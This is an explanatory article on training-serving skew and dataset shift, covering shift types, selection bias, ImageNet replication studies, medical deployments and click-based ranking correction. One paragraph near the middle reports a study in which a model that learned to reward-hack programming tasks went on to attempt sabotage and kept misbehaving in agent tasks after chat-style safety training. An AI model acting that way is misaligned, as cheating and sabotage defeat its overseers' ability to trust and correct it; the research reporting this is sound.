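# Training-serving skew and distribution shift in deployed models

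## What training-serving skew and dataset shift are

Training-serving skew is a gap between how well a machine-learning model performs during training and testing and how well it performs in serving, when it handles real requests. Dataset shift is a difference between the examples a model learned from and the cases it meets in use. Engineers who run search, advertising and recommendation systems tend to use "skew", while statisticians tend to use "shift" for the same practical problem. Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), give the example of a spam filter that takes a few years to build. Spam may have changed by the time the filter is ready, so good results on the old mail don't guarantee good results on the new mail.

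### Fitting, testing and serving a model

The developers of such a filter start with a collection of emails that people have already marked as spam or not spam. Each email is an example. It has an input x, made up of features such as whether the message contains the word "prize", and a correct answer y, also called the label. The model is a function f with many adjustable numbers inside it, and it turns an input into a prediction f(x). The developers also choose a loss L(f(x), y), which measures how wrong a prediction is. The simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, so that the average loss is just the error rate. A training algorithm then adjusts the numbers inside f to make the average loss over the n training examples as small as it can:

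(1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) call this average the empirical risk in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*. Fitting a model this way is called empirical risk minimisation.

A model with enough adjustable parameters can memorise its training examples, so a low training loss is weak evidence that it will predict well on new ones. Developers therefore set aside part of the collection before training and score the finished model on it, which is called a held-out test. If the score is good, they put the model into service. When a message arrives, a program computes its features, the model returns a prediction, and the mail system acts on it. The message has no label yet, so the developers can't compute the loss on it.

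What the developers want to know is the average loss over all the mail the filter will handle. That depends on how often each kind of message turns up, which is to say on a distribution. Let P be the distribution behind the collected examples and Q the distribution in use. The same model then has two expected losses:

Expected loss under P = Σ P(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

Expected loss under Q = Σ Q(x, y) × L(f(x), y)

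Each sum runs over every possible pair of input and answer. For continuous inputs the sum becomes an integral, as in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012). Both lines use the same model and loss, and only the weights differ.

A held-out test is a random draw from P. Its average loss therefore estimates the expected loss under P, and the estimate gets better as the test grows. Q appears nowhere in the calculation. When P and Q are equal this does no harm, and Amos Storkey, in the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, observes that textbook methods either presume a match or presume that a mismatch makes no difference. When they are unequal, the test is off by

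Σ [Q(x, y) − P(x, y)] × L(f(x), y)

This quantity is large when the model makes mistakes on the cases that become more common in use. It can be negative, since real use is sometimes easier than the test.

### Skew and shift

*Rules of Machine Learning*, Zinkevich's guide to Google's engineering practice, defines training-serving skew as a difference between a model's performance during training and during serving, and lists three causes. The training and serving systems may handle data differently, for instance when two programs count a customer's past purchases and only one leaves out refunds. The data may change between training and serving. Or a feedback loop may form, as when a ranking model puts an app at the top of the page, people click on it because it is at the top, and those clicks are used to train the next model.

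A teaching example in Google's guidance on monitoring shows how much a model's test results can differ from its performance in real use. A model predicts whether a new hospital patient has cancer, and one of its features is the hospital's name. Some hospitals specialise in cancer, so the name is a strong clue, and the model does extremely well on held-out test data that was carefully separated from the training data. It does terribly on new patients because most of them have no hospital yet, since the diagnosis is supposed to decide where they go. The test did not reveal this problem because every test record included the hospital's name.

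Dataset shift, which is defined more exactly, occurs whenever the joint distribution of inputs and answers differs between training and use, or P(x, y) ≠ Q(x, y). The word "test" can mislead readers of this literature. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use "test data" for data from the environment where the model will run, whereas an engineer's held-out test set comes from the training collection. In most papers, "training and test distributions" means P and Q.

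So skew is a difference in performance, and shift is a difference in distributions. A shift doesn't always cause skew. If a model is equally accurate on every kind of case, a new mix of cases doesn't change its accuracy. All of Zinkevich's causes of skew can also be dataset shift, as long as x stands for the values that reach the model. For example, if the serving program counts refunds and the training program did not, the distribution of x changes even though the customers are the same. Storkey calls this kind of change in measurement "domain shift".

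Some skew falls outside dataset shift. The served copy of a model may return a different output from the trained model for the same input, in which case f has changed but P and Q have not. Zinkevich's most general sense of skew also includes the ordinary drop in performance from training data to held-out data, although both come from P.

Other papers use "skew" more narrowly. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (2026) uses the term only for differences between the feature values a model received in training and those it receives in production. It names two sources: diverging code, and training records that include information from after the moment of prediction. *USDB* (2026), which describes storage for recommender systems at the Chinese technology company ByteDance, also uses the term for mismatched data. ByteDance's engineers frequently see models improve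 offline on AUC, the chance that a model scores a positive example above a negative one, but do worse in A/B tests, which split live users between an old model and a new one. They attribute much of this to a mismatch between the user behaviour histories the model received in training and in serving.

Google alone has at least three definitions of training-serving skew, including Zinkevich's. Google's monitoring guidance defines it as a difference in input data between training and serving, either in the raw records ("schema skew") or in the values that code computes from them ("feature skew"). Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* defines it as a difference between a feature's distribution in production and its distribution in the training data, and calls a change in the production distribution over time "drift".

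Health and ethics writers use the term "training-serving skew" differently. *AI Fairness in Practice* (2024) applies it to a model deployed in a different region from the one that supplied its data, or on the same population much later. *Deep Learning for Epidemiologists* (2022) uses it when test-set performance overstates real-world performance, and compares this to what epidemiologists call a lack of external validity.

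A team that defines skew as pipeline errors can check its code, find no errors and conclude that it has no skew, while the model still performs poorly for people who were rare in the training data. Zinkevich's definition starts with the symptom, which is usually the only evidence available at first.

### Covariate, label and concept shift

Saying that P and Q differ does not say how, and the remedy depends on how. A joint distribution can be split into two factors in two ways:

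P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x, y) = P(y) × P(x | y)

P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is once the input is known. P(y) is how often each answer occurs, and P(x | y) is how likely each input is among cases with that answer. Both equations are always true, but Moreno-Torres and colleagues match each to a direction of cause and effect. In credit card fraud, as they see it, the user's behaviour determines whether there is fraud, so x is the cause and it is natural to start from P(x). In medical diagnosis, the disease produces the symptoms, so y is the cause. The common kinds of shift differ in which factor has changed.

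**Covariate shift** is a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same. ("Covariate" is a statistical term for an input.) Storkey's example is a model that uses recent smoking habits to predict the risk of lung cancer in five years. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much. If we ignore complications such as passive smoking, the ban does not change the risk for a person with given habits.

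Storkey argues that if a model has P(y | x) right, its prediction for a given smoker stays right under covariate shift, whatever other people do. But models are approximations. A straight line fitted to a curve is closest to it where the training points are dense, and covariate shift moves the cases elsewhere. Even a perfect model can have a higher expected loss after the shift, because the answer is less certain for some inputs than for others and the shift can make those inputs more common.

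**Label shift** is a change in P(y) while P(x | y) stays the same. Moreno-Torres and colleagues, like Storkey, call it prior probability shift. Suppose the word "invoice" occurs in 40% of spam and 2% of other mail, and half of all mail is spam. Out of 1,000 messages, 200 spam messages and 10 others contain the word, so a message with "invoice" in it is spam 95% of the time. If spam falls to a tenth of the mail and those percentages stay the same, the counts become 40 and 18. A message with the word is then spam only 69% of the time, and a filter that still assumes the old proportion of spam will throw away good mail.

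**Concept shift** is a change in the right answer for the same input, where P(y | x) changes while P(x) stays the same. For example, a flat with the same floor area on the same street sells for a different price five years later. When the change happens over time, it is usually called concept drift. A monitor that compares only feature distributions, as Google Cloud's definition of skew suggests, would miss this change because the mix of flats on the market is the same as before. The spam example complicates the definition slightly, because the answer for a given message changed there too. Moreno-Torres and colleagues separate the cases by cause and effect. When the answer produces the input, they use the term concept shift only if P(x | y) changes.

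Researchers don't always use these terms as defined here. Moreno-Torres and colleagues wrote their paper because researchers were using different names for the same concept and the same name for different concepts. They found "covariate shift" defined in one place as a change in inputs with P(y | x) held fixed, and in an earlier paper by David Cieslak and Nitesh Chawla as a change in P(y | x) itself. Usage is still not fully settled. For example, Tamang and colleagues extend concept shift to include inputs from a class that was absent from training, such as a fox shown to a model that knows only cats and dogs.

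Real changes can also mix the types. In 2012, Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought that cases in which both factors change were rarer and impossible to solve. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, a page of software documentation, says that real events often involve all three types at once, which seems the safer assumption. When a hospital model moves to another country, the patients' ages, the share who are ill and the way doctors record a diagnosis can all change.

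### What a held-out test cannot show

Storkey opens his chapter with a camera company that has developed pattern recognition software for its own cameras and wants to sell it for use on others. Put invented numbers on that story. Group A is photographs from the company's own cameras, and the model is right on 95% of them. Group B is photographs from other brands, and the model is right on 70%. The company's collection is 95% A and 5% B, so the held-out test gives an accuracy of

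0.95 × 95% + 0.05 × 70% = 93.75%

Once the software is on sale, half of the photographs come from other brands:

0.50 × 95% + 0.50 × 70% = 82.5%

Errors rise from 625 to 1,750 in every 10,000 photographs, even though the model and its accuracy within each group stay the same. University of Pennsylvania course notes titled *distribution shift* call this subpopulation shift, in which the same groups are present in different proportions.

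A bigger test does not help. Chance typically moves the score by about a quarter of a percentage point with 10,000 photographs and about a fortieth of a point with a million, so the larger test only makes the company very sure that accuracy on P is 93.75%. Separate scores for each group would help more. Google recommends them, giving the example of a model that does well overall but badly in the Sahara desert. But someone has to think of dividing the photographs by brand, and even then the scores don't show that B will make up half of real use. If the collection had held no B photographs, the overall score would have been 95% and the company could not have calculated a separate score for B.

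The extra error on group B is an example of sustained loss, which is error on some part of real use that persists because neither training nor testing exposes it. Suppose the company can either raise accuracy on A from 95% to 96% or raise accuracy on B from 70% to 80%. On the held-out test, the improvement to A adds 0.95 of a point to overall accuracy and the improvement to B adds only 0.5, so a company that goes by the test picks A. In use, the improvement to A would have added half a point and the improvement to B five points. Training has the same bias, because B contributes only a twentieth of the weight in the average that the algorithm minimises. Retraining every month on fresh photographs doesn't change this as long as they arrive in the old proportions.

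## Training on selected examples

The imaginary camera company had a collection that was 95% its own photographs, presumably because those were the easiest to get. Developers build most training sets in a similar way, by keeping part of a larger pool of possible examples. They discard blurred photographs, emails on which two annotators disagreed, and patient records with gaps. Developers call deliberate selection curation, but a lot of selection happens without anyone deciding on it. *Learning and Evaluating Classifiers under Sample Selection Bias* (Zadrozny, 2004) gives two examples. A model that predicts the side effects of a treatment can learn only from patients whom doctors chose to treat, and a model that predicts where an animal species lives learns mostly from regions that are easy to reach.

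One formula covers all of this. Let P(selected | x, y) be the chance that a case with input x and answer y enters the training set. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of the training set, P, in terms of the distribution in use, Q:

P(x, y) = Q(x, y) × P(selected | x, y) / P(selected)

P(selected) is the overall share of cases selected for the training set. If every case has the same chance of selection, the fraction equals 1 and P equals Q. Otherwise, the training set contains too many of the cases that are more likely to be selected, and a test set held out from the same collection has the same distortion. Ranking systems also select their data, because people can click only on what the system displays. A team that takes all its data from one hospital is selecting too. The model's errors depend on whether the chance of selection varies with the input, the answer or both.

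### Selection on the input alone

If a clinic discards dark photographs without knowing which patients are ill, then among photographs of any given darkness, it discards those of ill and healthy patients at the same rate. The result is covariate shift, because the training set has proportionally fewer dark photographs but P(y | x) is the same in training as in use.

A model can still make large errors on inputs outside its training range. Suppose the true rule is y = x² with no noise, the training inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the model can only fit a straight line. The line with the smallest mean squared error is y = x − 1/6, and its error is 1/180, or about 0.0056. A held-out test from the same range would confirm that figure. If the model then receives inputs between 1 and 2, its errors are much larger. At x = 2 the right answer is 4, but the line gives 1.83. Over the whole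 of the new range, the mean squared error is 241/180, or about 1.34, which is 241 times as large.

More data from the first range does not help with the second. A million extra points would bring the slope closer to 1 and the intercept closer to −1/6, but the best line for the second range is y = 3x − 13/6, which also has an error of only 1/180.

If the developers had collected inputs from the whole range between 0 and 2, they would have fitted the line y = 2x − 2/3, which has an error of 16/180 on each half. Its error is 16 times the original line's on a held-out test from the first range, but only about one-fifteenth of the original line's on the second.

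The errors in this example arise because the model can only fit a straight line. A model that could fit a parabola would have recovered y = x² from the first range and made no errors on the second. Hidetoshi Shimodaira gave the general result in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). With enough data, covariate shift pulls the fitted parameters away from the right ones only if the model is misspecified, meaning that no setting of its parameters reproduces the true P(y | x).

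*Lecture 3* (Tian, 2024), a set of course slides, gives a short derivation. Let the loss be the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer. For any single input, the expected loss is smallest when the model's probabilities equal the true ones. If one setting of the parameters achieves this at every input, it also minimizes any weighted average of the loss over inputs. Covariate shift changes only the weights, so the same setting remains the best. If no setting matches the true probabilities at every input, the fit is a compromise, and the weights determine where the errors fall.

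However, nobody can tell from the selected data whether the model is well specified where data are missing. In the example, the parabola works beyond 1 only by assumption. Points between 0 and 1 look the same whether the true curve continues as a parabola or bends away at 1. Zadrozny therefore requires every input to have a nonzero chance of selection. Even then, the estimates are noisier where that chance is low.

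Zadrozny tested this on the Adult dataset, a standard collection of census records. In the biased training sets, people under 30 were nine times as likely to be included as older people. For each of several training set sizes, Zadrozny drew 50 biased and 50 unbiased sets, fitted four kinds of model and scored them all on the full, unbiased test set.

The extra error from the biased data shrank as the training set grew with logistic regression, but not with a support vector machine, which looks for the widest gap between two classes. Naive Bayes, which treats the features as independent once the class is known, got worse as Zadrozny added more biased examples. Decision trees did well, which Zadrozny hadn't expected.

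Zadrozny explains most of these results by dividing methods into "local" ones, whose output depends only on P(y | x) given enough data, and "global" ones, whose output also depends on P(x). Zadrozny classes logistic regression as local, but by Shimodaira's result that is correct only when the true relationship has a logistic shape. Zadrozny's illustration met this condition because its points were drawn from a logistic curve, and the census data apparently came close enough. Not every dataset will, so a developer can't tell from the method alone whether selection will hurt it.

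### Selection on the answer

Developers often select training examples by their label deliberately. When a disease is rare, they may keep every ill patient and only a small share of the healthy ones, so that each group makes up half of the training set. The patients kept are still typical of their group, so P(x | y) is right and only P(y) is wrong, which makes this a label shift. The model learns what illness looks like, but it also learns that half of all patients are ill, which is far too high for a rare disease.

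Suppose a test flags 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity). In a balanced set of 1,000 cases, it flags 450 of the 500 people who are ill and 50 of the 500 who are healthy. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are ill, is 450 out of 500, or 90%. If the test is then used on 1,000 people of whom 5% are ill, it flags 45 of the 50 who are ill and 95 of the 950 who are healthy, so its precision falls to 45 out of 140, or about 32%.

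The test itself has not changed. Its accuracy is 90% in both populations, so a team that tracks only accuracy would notice nothing. (A rule that called everybody healthy would be right 95% of the time in the second population, which is one reason to be wary of accuracy when one answer is rare.)

This kind of distortion is easy to undo if the developers know how they selected:

odds in use = odds in training × P(selected | healthy) / P(selected | ill)

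To balance a population in which 5% are ill, developers keep all the ill patients and one in 19 of the healthy ones. A flagged patient in the balanced set has 9 to 1 odds of being ill. Dividing those odds by 19 gives 9 to 19, or the 32% from before. This correction requires no retraining, but it needs either a record of how the developers balanced the set or a good estimate of how common the disease is where the model will run, and sometimes a team has neither.

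### Selection on both

Selection is most harmful when the chance of being selected depends on the outcome even among cases with the same input. Suppose a bank has 100 loan applicants who look identical in its records, and 20 of them would default. A loan officer meets them and, on instinct, turns away half of the future defaulters and a tenth of the rest. That leaves 10 defaulters among 82 borrowers. A model trained on the bank's loans learns that such applicants default 12% of the time, when the true rate is 20%. A held-out test on other past loans will also show 12%. If the bank then replaces the officer with the model, 20% of the borrowers it approves from this group will default.

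Here P(y | x) itself is wrong in the training data, so a more flexible model will only fit the wrong distribution more closely.

In economics, Heckman (1979) analysed this problem in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* and applied the analysis to women's labour supply. Wages are recorded only for women with jobs. Among women with the same education, those who could earn only a low wage are more likely to stay out of paid work, so recorded wages are higher than the average woman would be offered. A regression of wages on education treats each wage as a value on a line plus an error. The errors average zero at every level of education across all women, but not among working women alone. Their average error can vary with education, which gives the fitted line the wrong slope.

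Heckman treated that average as a variable missing from the regression, which is why he used the term "specification error" in his title. If the regression errors follow a normal distribution, the analyst can estimate each woman's chance of having a job, use it to calculate the missing average, and add that average to the regression as an input. The work helped Heckman win a Nobel prize. Zadrozny points out that the procedure applies only to linear regression, which limits its use in machine learning.

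For other models, Zadrozny sees no hope of learning the right relationship from the selected sample alone. The developers also need the variables that controlled the selection, for both selected and rejected cases. If all of those variables are part of x, the selection depends on the input alone and the problem becomes the milder one. In the side-effects example, that means recording whatever the doctors looked at when they decided whom to treat. Zadrozny considers selection on the input the most important case in practice, which seems optimistic for curated datasets. An annotator who decides whether a photograph matches the word "throne" is judging the input and the answer together, and nobody records the basis for the decision.

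### Curated photographs

ImageNet, for years the main benchmark in image recognition, is made up of selected examples. Its makers collected candidate photographs from image search engines, showed them to paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, and kept those that a convincing majority agreed showed the named object. The usual version has 1,000 classes and a validation set of 50,000 images, which researchers use as the test set.

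Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated ImageNet's collection procedure to see whether models would do as well on a new test set. They took photographs uploaded in a similar period from Flickr, which had also supplied the original. At least ten Mechanical Turk workers judged each image in nearly the same task as before. The share of workers who accepted an image was its selection frequency. For each class, they chose ten new images whose selection frequencies matched those of the original images, for a total of 10,000.

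Every model tested did worse on the new set, by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 83% to 72%. With 10,000 images, chance could explain about one point at most. The researchers also doubted that years of tuning against the old test set caused the drop, because the newest models should then have lost the most, but they lost slightly less than the others.

The team then built two more test sets from the same Flickr pool, with stricter rules for choosing images:

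| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original's frequencies | 73% | −11.8 points |
| At least 70% of workers accept | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most accepted in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

The researchers had checked all three image sets by hand for wrong labels. Changing the rule for choosing images from one pool of correctly labelled photographs changed average accuracy by 14 points. The accuracies of the convolutional networks in the study spanned about the same range, excluding AlexNet, the 2012 network that started the deep-learning boom, and a few similarly accurate models. An ImageNet score from that period therefore depended about as much on how the photographs were chosen as on which network developers used.

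Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, argued that the matching had gone wrong. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how many people would accept an image. Most raw Flickr candidates are poor matches for their labels, so the true figure for a candidate that scores 75% is probably lower. An ImageNet photograph with the same score has already been through one filter, so its true figure is probably higher. Matching images by score therefore fills the new set with harder images. In their simple model of the process, with ten workers per image and one plausible choice of distributions, 29% of the supposedly matched set still follows the distribution of the raw pool.

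They checked this by showing each image to 40 workers. The original images had an average selection frequency of 85.2% and the new ones 80.7%, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured the new ones as slightly higher. After they corrected for the remaining noise, only 3.6 points (±1.5) of the 11.7-point average drop were left.

The replication probably used harder photographs than the original, which would explain most of the drop in accuracy. Both groups agree, however, that accuracy depends strongly on selection frequency, so the correction offers little reassurance about how a classifier will perform on photographs that crowd workers haven't approved.

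In *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024) offer another explanation for the drop. Many photographs show several objects, but the usual scoring method counts only one as correct. They found more than one valid label for about 48% of the new images and 16% of the original ones. When they accepted any valid label, the drop for 315 models shrank from 6–14 points to 0–11, and 78 models lost less than a point. The 48% and 16% come from separate relabelling projects, though, and an earlier count on 1,000 images from each set gave 34.4% and 30.0%, so the difference between the two sets may be smaller than they think.

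*ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) deliberately moved further from the curated original. The researchers observed that photographs on the web tend to show a chair upright, from the front and in a room where one expects a chair. They paid people to photograph objects at home and randomly assigned how to turn each object, where to put it and which angle to photograph it from. The resulting 50,000 images cover 313 classes, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On those shared classes, leading models from 2012 to 2018 dropped 40–45% from their ImageNet performance.

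Critics thought some of this was unfair. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) criticises the use of cluttered scenes to test models built to recognise single objects. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reports that cropping the pictures to the object raises accuracy, and that people also find many of the images hard. But even after cropping, the models did much worse than on ImageNet.

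These results are now history. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *MoE-ViE*, a paper from Meta, give scores for current image encoders, which are models that turn a picture into numbers for other programs to use. The strongest in their comparison, PE-core G, gets 85.4% on ImageNet, 80.2% on the replication and 88.2% on ObjectNet. Their own largest model gets 85.1%, 80.0% and 87.0%. A comparison from September 2026, *IronViT*, also puts PE-core among the two best on average over ImageNet and four altered versions of it. The gap on the replication is about half of what it was for the best model of 2019, and the gap on ObjectNet has gone. (ObjectNet has fewer classes to mix up, so the scores on the two sets aren't strictly comparable.)

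The selection of training images is part of what changed. The older models learned from ImageNet's curated training images. Zhang and colleagues trained their model on 3.5 billion captioned pictures, which include far more odd angles and backgrounds, and tested it without first fitting it to ImageNet. With so many pictures, some test images may have ended up in the training data. Barbu and colleagues foresaw this and put a one-pixel red border around every ObjectNet image so that people could search for copies.

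Data can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also trained a small and a larger standard model on the same collection, and their accuracy gaps differed. The small one scored 67.5% on ImageNet and 50.6% on ObjectNet, a gap of 17 points. The larger one, which also divides each picture into finer patches, scored 79.7% and 74.9%, a gap of 5. One would expect this from Shimodaira's result, since a more flexible model has to compromise less between common and uncommon inputs.

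### Photographs that a clinic could not use

Benchmarks contain some hard images, but in medicine the selection can remove them altogether. Google built a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, in photographs of the back of the eye. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) compared the model with human graders on 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, excluding any photograph too poor to grade.

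Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, then observed the system in use at eleven Thai clinics and interviewed the nurses who used it. The field research took place in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai, according to Google's *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*. Some of the nurses' photographs fell below the system's quality threshold, and the system did not grade them. Some patients therefore got no diagnosis from the model, and an accuracy figure calculated on gradable images excludes them.

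*Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a later study in the same country, included these patients. It followed 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020, with specialists checking every image. The model was 94.7% accurate for sight-threatening disease. The clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, swelling of the central retina, poor eyesight or an ungradable image. The model's accuracy held up well outside the laboratory, but because ungradable images also led to referrals, a clinic estimating how much specialist time the system will save has to include them.

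### Exam questions and real patients

Medical exam questions are also curated inputs. A doctor writes them, choosing the relevant symptoms and describing them in medical language. Language models do very well on such questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues tested how models perform when the input comes from ordinary people.

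The researchers, most of them at Oxford, recruited 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the right course of action for each, on a scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a sensible person should consider. The researchers assigned the participants at random to one of four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge. Each group gave 600 responses.

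When given the full scenario directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. People without chatbots chose the right action about as often as those who used them, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

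According to the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants, depending on the model, so roughly 25 points were lost because the models received different input. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message left out information the model needed. Two people described the same kind of brain haemorrhage in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The larger part of the loss came after the model had answered. The models named an average of about two conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were right, and people who had a right one on the screen often didn't pick it. That part isn't dataset shift in any of the senses defined so far, and training the model on messier messages might not fix it.

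The usual substitutes for such a trial predicted its results poorly. The researchers tested the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got that scenario right. When a language model played the patient, it named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real users did, and the scenarios it did badly on were different from theirs.

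The trial ran between August and October 2024, and its percentages are out of date because all three models are now far behind the best ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on exams but think it is unclear whether the people who use them will also do better, which only another trial with real people could settle.

Developers also select the prompts they use to train a model to behave safely. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) studied a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and then developed worse habits, such as attempting sabotage. The researchers gave it ordinary safety training with prompts that resembled chat conversations. Afterwards, the model behaved well in tests that resembled chats but still misbehaved in agent tasks, where a model acts through tools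 instead of just answering. In the selection model, agent tasks had almost no chance of entering the safety training. Using more varied safety prompts was one of the remedies that worked. The researchers had taught the model about ways to cheat beforehand, so the experiment shows that safety training can fail in this way but doesn't measure how often it does.

### When curation is worth it

Developers still have reason to filter the data they train on. Recht and colleagues had to sort their candidate images by hand because many search results had little or nothing to do with the search term. Wrong labels are especially harmful in a test set. If there are two classes and a random 20% of the labels are wrong, a model that is right 95% of the time will score 77%, and one that is right 97% of the time will score 78.2%. The wrong labels reduce the difference between the models from 2 percentage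 points to 1.2.

Curation can also make each label more informative. If 5% of patients are ill, a random sample of 1,000 contains about 50 ill patients, and an estimate of the test's sensitivity will typically be off by about 4 percentage points by chance. A balanced sample of the same size contains 500 ill patients, which reduces this error to 1.3 points. The balanced sample has the wrong base rate, but the developers can correct for that if they know how they sampled. For rare conditions, this trade-off is usually worthwhile.

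Curation is less likely to help when it removes a whole kind of case, and the result depends on how common that kind is in use. Suppose that training only on clear photographs lowers the error rate on clear photographs from 8% to 5% but raises it on poor ones from 20% to 40%. If w is the share of poor photographs in real use, the gain is 3 × (1 − w) percentage points and the harm is 20 × w points. These are equal when w is 3/23, or about 13%, so curation gives a better model only when poor photographs are less common than that. A held-out test set taken from the curated data contains no poor photographs, so in this example it will favour curation whatever their true share is.

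Developers can often get cleaner labels without discarding hard cases. If annotators disagree about a photograph, the team can ask more annotators to label it. The team can also estimate w easily by counting the blurred photographs in a random sample of incoming images, taken before any filtering, since recognizing blur doesn't require a diagnosis. With a sample of 400, an estimate of 13% will typically be off by less than two percentage points due to chance.

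## Training on clicks from top-ranked results

Search engine developers can't easily collect clicks on a random sample of results, because people click only after the engine has ranked the results. Developers train on clicks anyway because they are cheap and plentiful, whereas expert judges are expensive and usually can't review searches of someone's private email. The log records what each person clicked and at which rank, but not what they looked at, so the person may have rejected an unclicked result or never seen it.

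People tend to click highly ranked results, whatever their quality. Because of this tendency, called position bias, a click log partly reflects the ranking users saw.

### Where people look and what they click

Joachims, Granka and colleagues (2005), in *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback*, used an eye tracker to compare which search results people looked at with which they clicked. They asked 34 Cornell students to answer ten questions, starting from Google, and got usable eye recordings from 29. The students looked at the first and second results almost equally often, but clicked the first far more often. Results below the sixth got much less attention, probably because only the first five or six fitted on the screen. Before clicking the first result, students had looked at the second 57% of the time and at the fifth only 9% of the time.

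Attention explains only part of this, since the students preferred the first result even when they had seen the second. The researchers call this trust bias. Students clicked links that Google ranked highly even when they had looked at more relevant ones.

In a second experiment, the researchers secretly reversed Google's results for some students. The average rank of a click moved from 2.66 to 4.03. It would have stayed at 2.66 if students had chosen purely by position, and moved to about 8.3 on a page of ten if they had chosen purely by relevance. The observed average is much closer to the position-only figure, though the reversed group was tiny, with usable eye recordings from only five students.

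Most methods for correcting clicks start from the examination model:

P(click) = P(examined at rank k) × P(relevant)

"Relevant" here means the person would click the result if they looked at it. A relevance of 0.4 means 40% of people who make this search would click the result if they looked at it.

The model assumes that people judge a result the same way wherever it appears, which trust bias contradicts. It also assumes that the chance of examination depends only on rank. Craswell, Taylor and colleagues (2008), in *An experimental comparison of click position-bias models*, tested this second assumption by altering the rankings of a major search engine. A simple decline in attention from rank to rank fitted the clicks poorly. For the early ranks, the best fit came from a "cascade" model, in which people read from the top and leave as soon as they find something worthwhile. In this model,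 if the first two results have relevance 0.4 and 0.6, only (1 − 0.4) × (1 − 0.6), or 24%, of people reach the third. If both have relevance 0.1, 81% do. A single examination rate for rank three is therefore an average over many pages and can be wrong for any one of them.

### How a ranking confirms itself

Suppose that a search engine puts result A first and result B fifth, and that B is the better result:

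| Result | Rank | Examination | Relevance | Clicks per 1,000 searches | Clicks ÷ examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 360 | 400 |
| B | 5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 180 | 600 |

A model trained on raw clicks scores A at 0.36 and B at 0.18, so A stays on top. The next log has the same click rates, so the next model has the same error. Logging more searches doesn't correct it, and held-out clicks from the same log would match both scores.

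Dividing the clicks by the examination rates recovers the true relevances, 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If the engine then swaps the two results, B gets 540 clicks and A gets 120, for a total of 660, compared with 540 before the swap.

The log marks results that nobody examined as not clicked, so a model trained on it treats missing labels as negative ones. If the log left those results out, this would be selection on the input, the milder kind, because the chance that a result is examined depends on its rank, which the engine records.

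### Inverse propensity scoring

Joachims, Swaminathan and Schnabel (2016), in *Unbiased Learning-to-Rank with Biased Feedback*, turned this division into a training method. The propensity of a click is the chance that the person examined the result at the rank where they saw it. The method, inverse propensity scoring, counts each click in proportion to one over its propensity. (It is a form of importance weighting.)

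Their loss for an ordering is the sum of the ranks that it gives to the relevant results, so a good ordering has a low loss. Nobody knows all the relevant results, so they estimate the loss from the clicked ones:

Estimated loss = sum over clicked results of (rank in the new ordering) ÷ (examination rate at the old rank)

If the old system showed a relevant result at a rank with examination rate p, the person clicks it with probability p, and a click adds (new rank)/p to the sum. On average, the result therefore adds p × (new rank)/p, which is its new rank. An irrelevant result gets no clicks and adds nothing. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning right on average, as long as every relevant result had some chance of being examined. Calculating it doesn't require knowing which of the unclicked results the person looked at.

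In the example, the loss per search from raw clicks is 0.36 × 1 + 0.18 × 5 = 1.26 for the existing order and 0.36 × 5 + 0.18 × 1 = 1.98 for the swapped order, so the wrong order has the lower loss. After the division, the loss is 3.4 for the existing order and 2.6 for the swapped order, which is the correct one.

People also click irrelevant results by mistake. This makes the estimated losses wrong, but with enough data it doesn't change which ordering has the lowest loss. The mistaken clicks add the same amount to every ordering's loss, because the ranks on a page always have the same total. This argument requires that people make mistakes at the same rate at every rank, so trust bias would undermine it. A more detailed click model could account for this bias.

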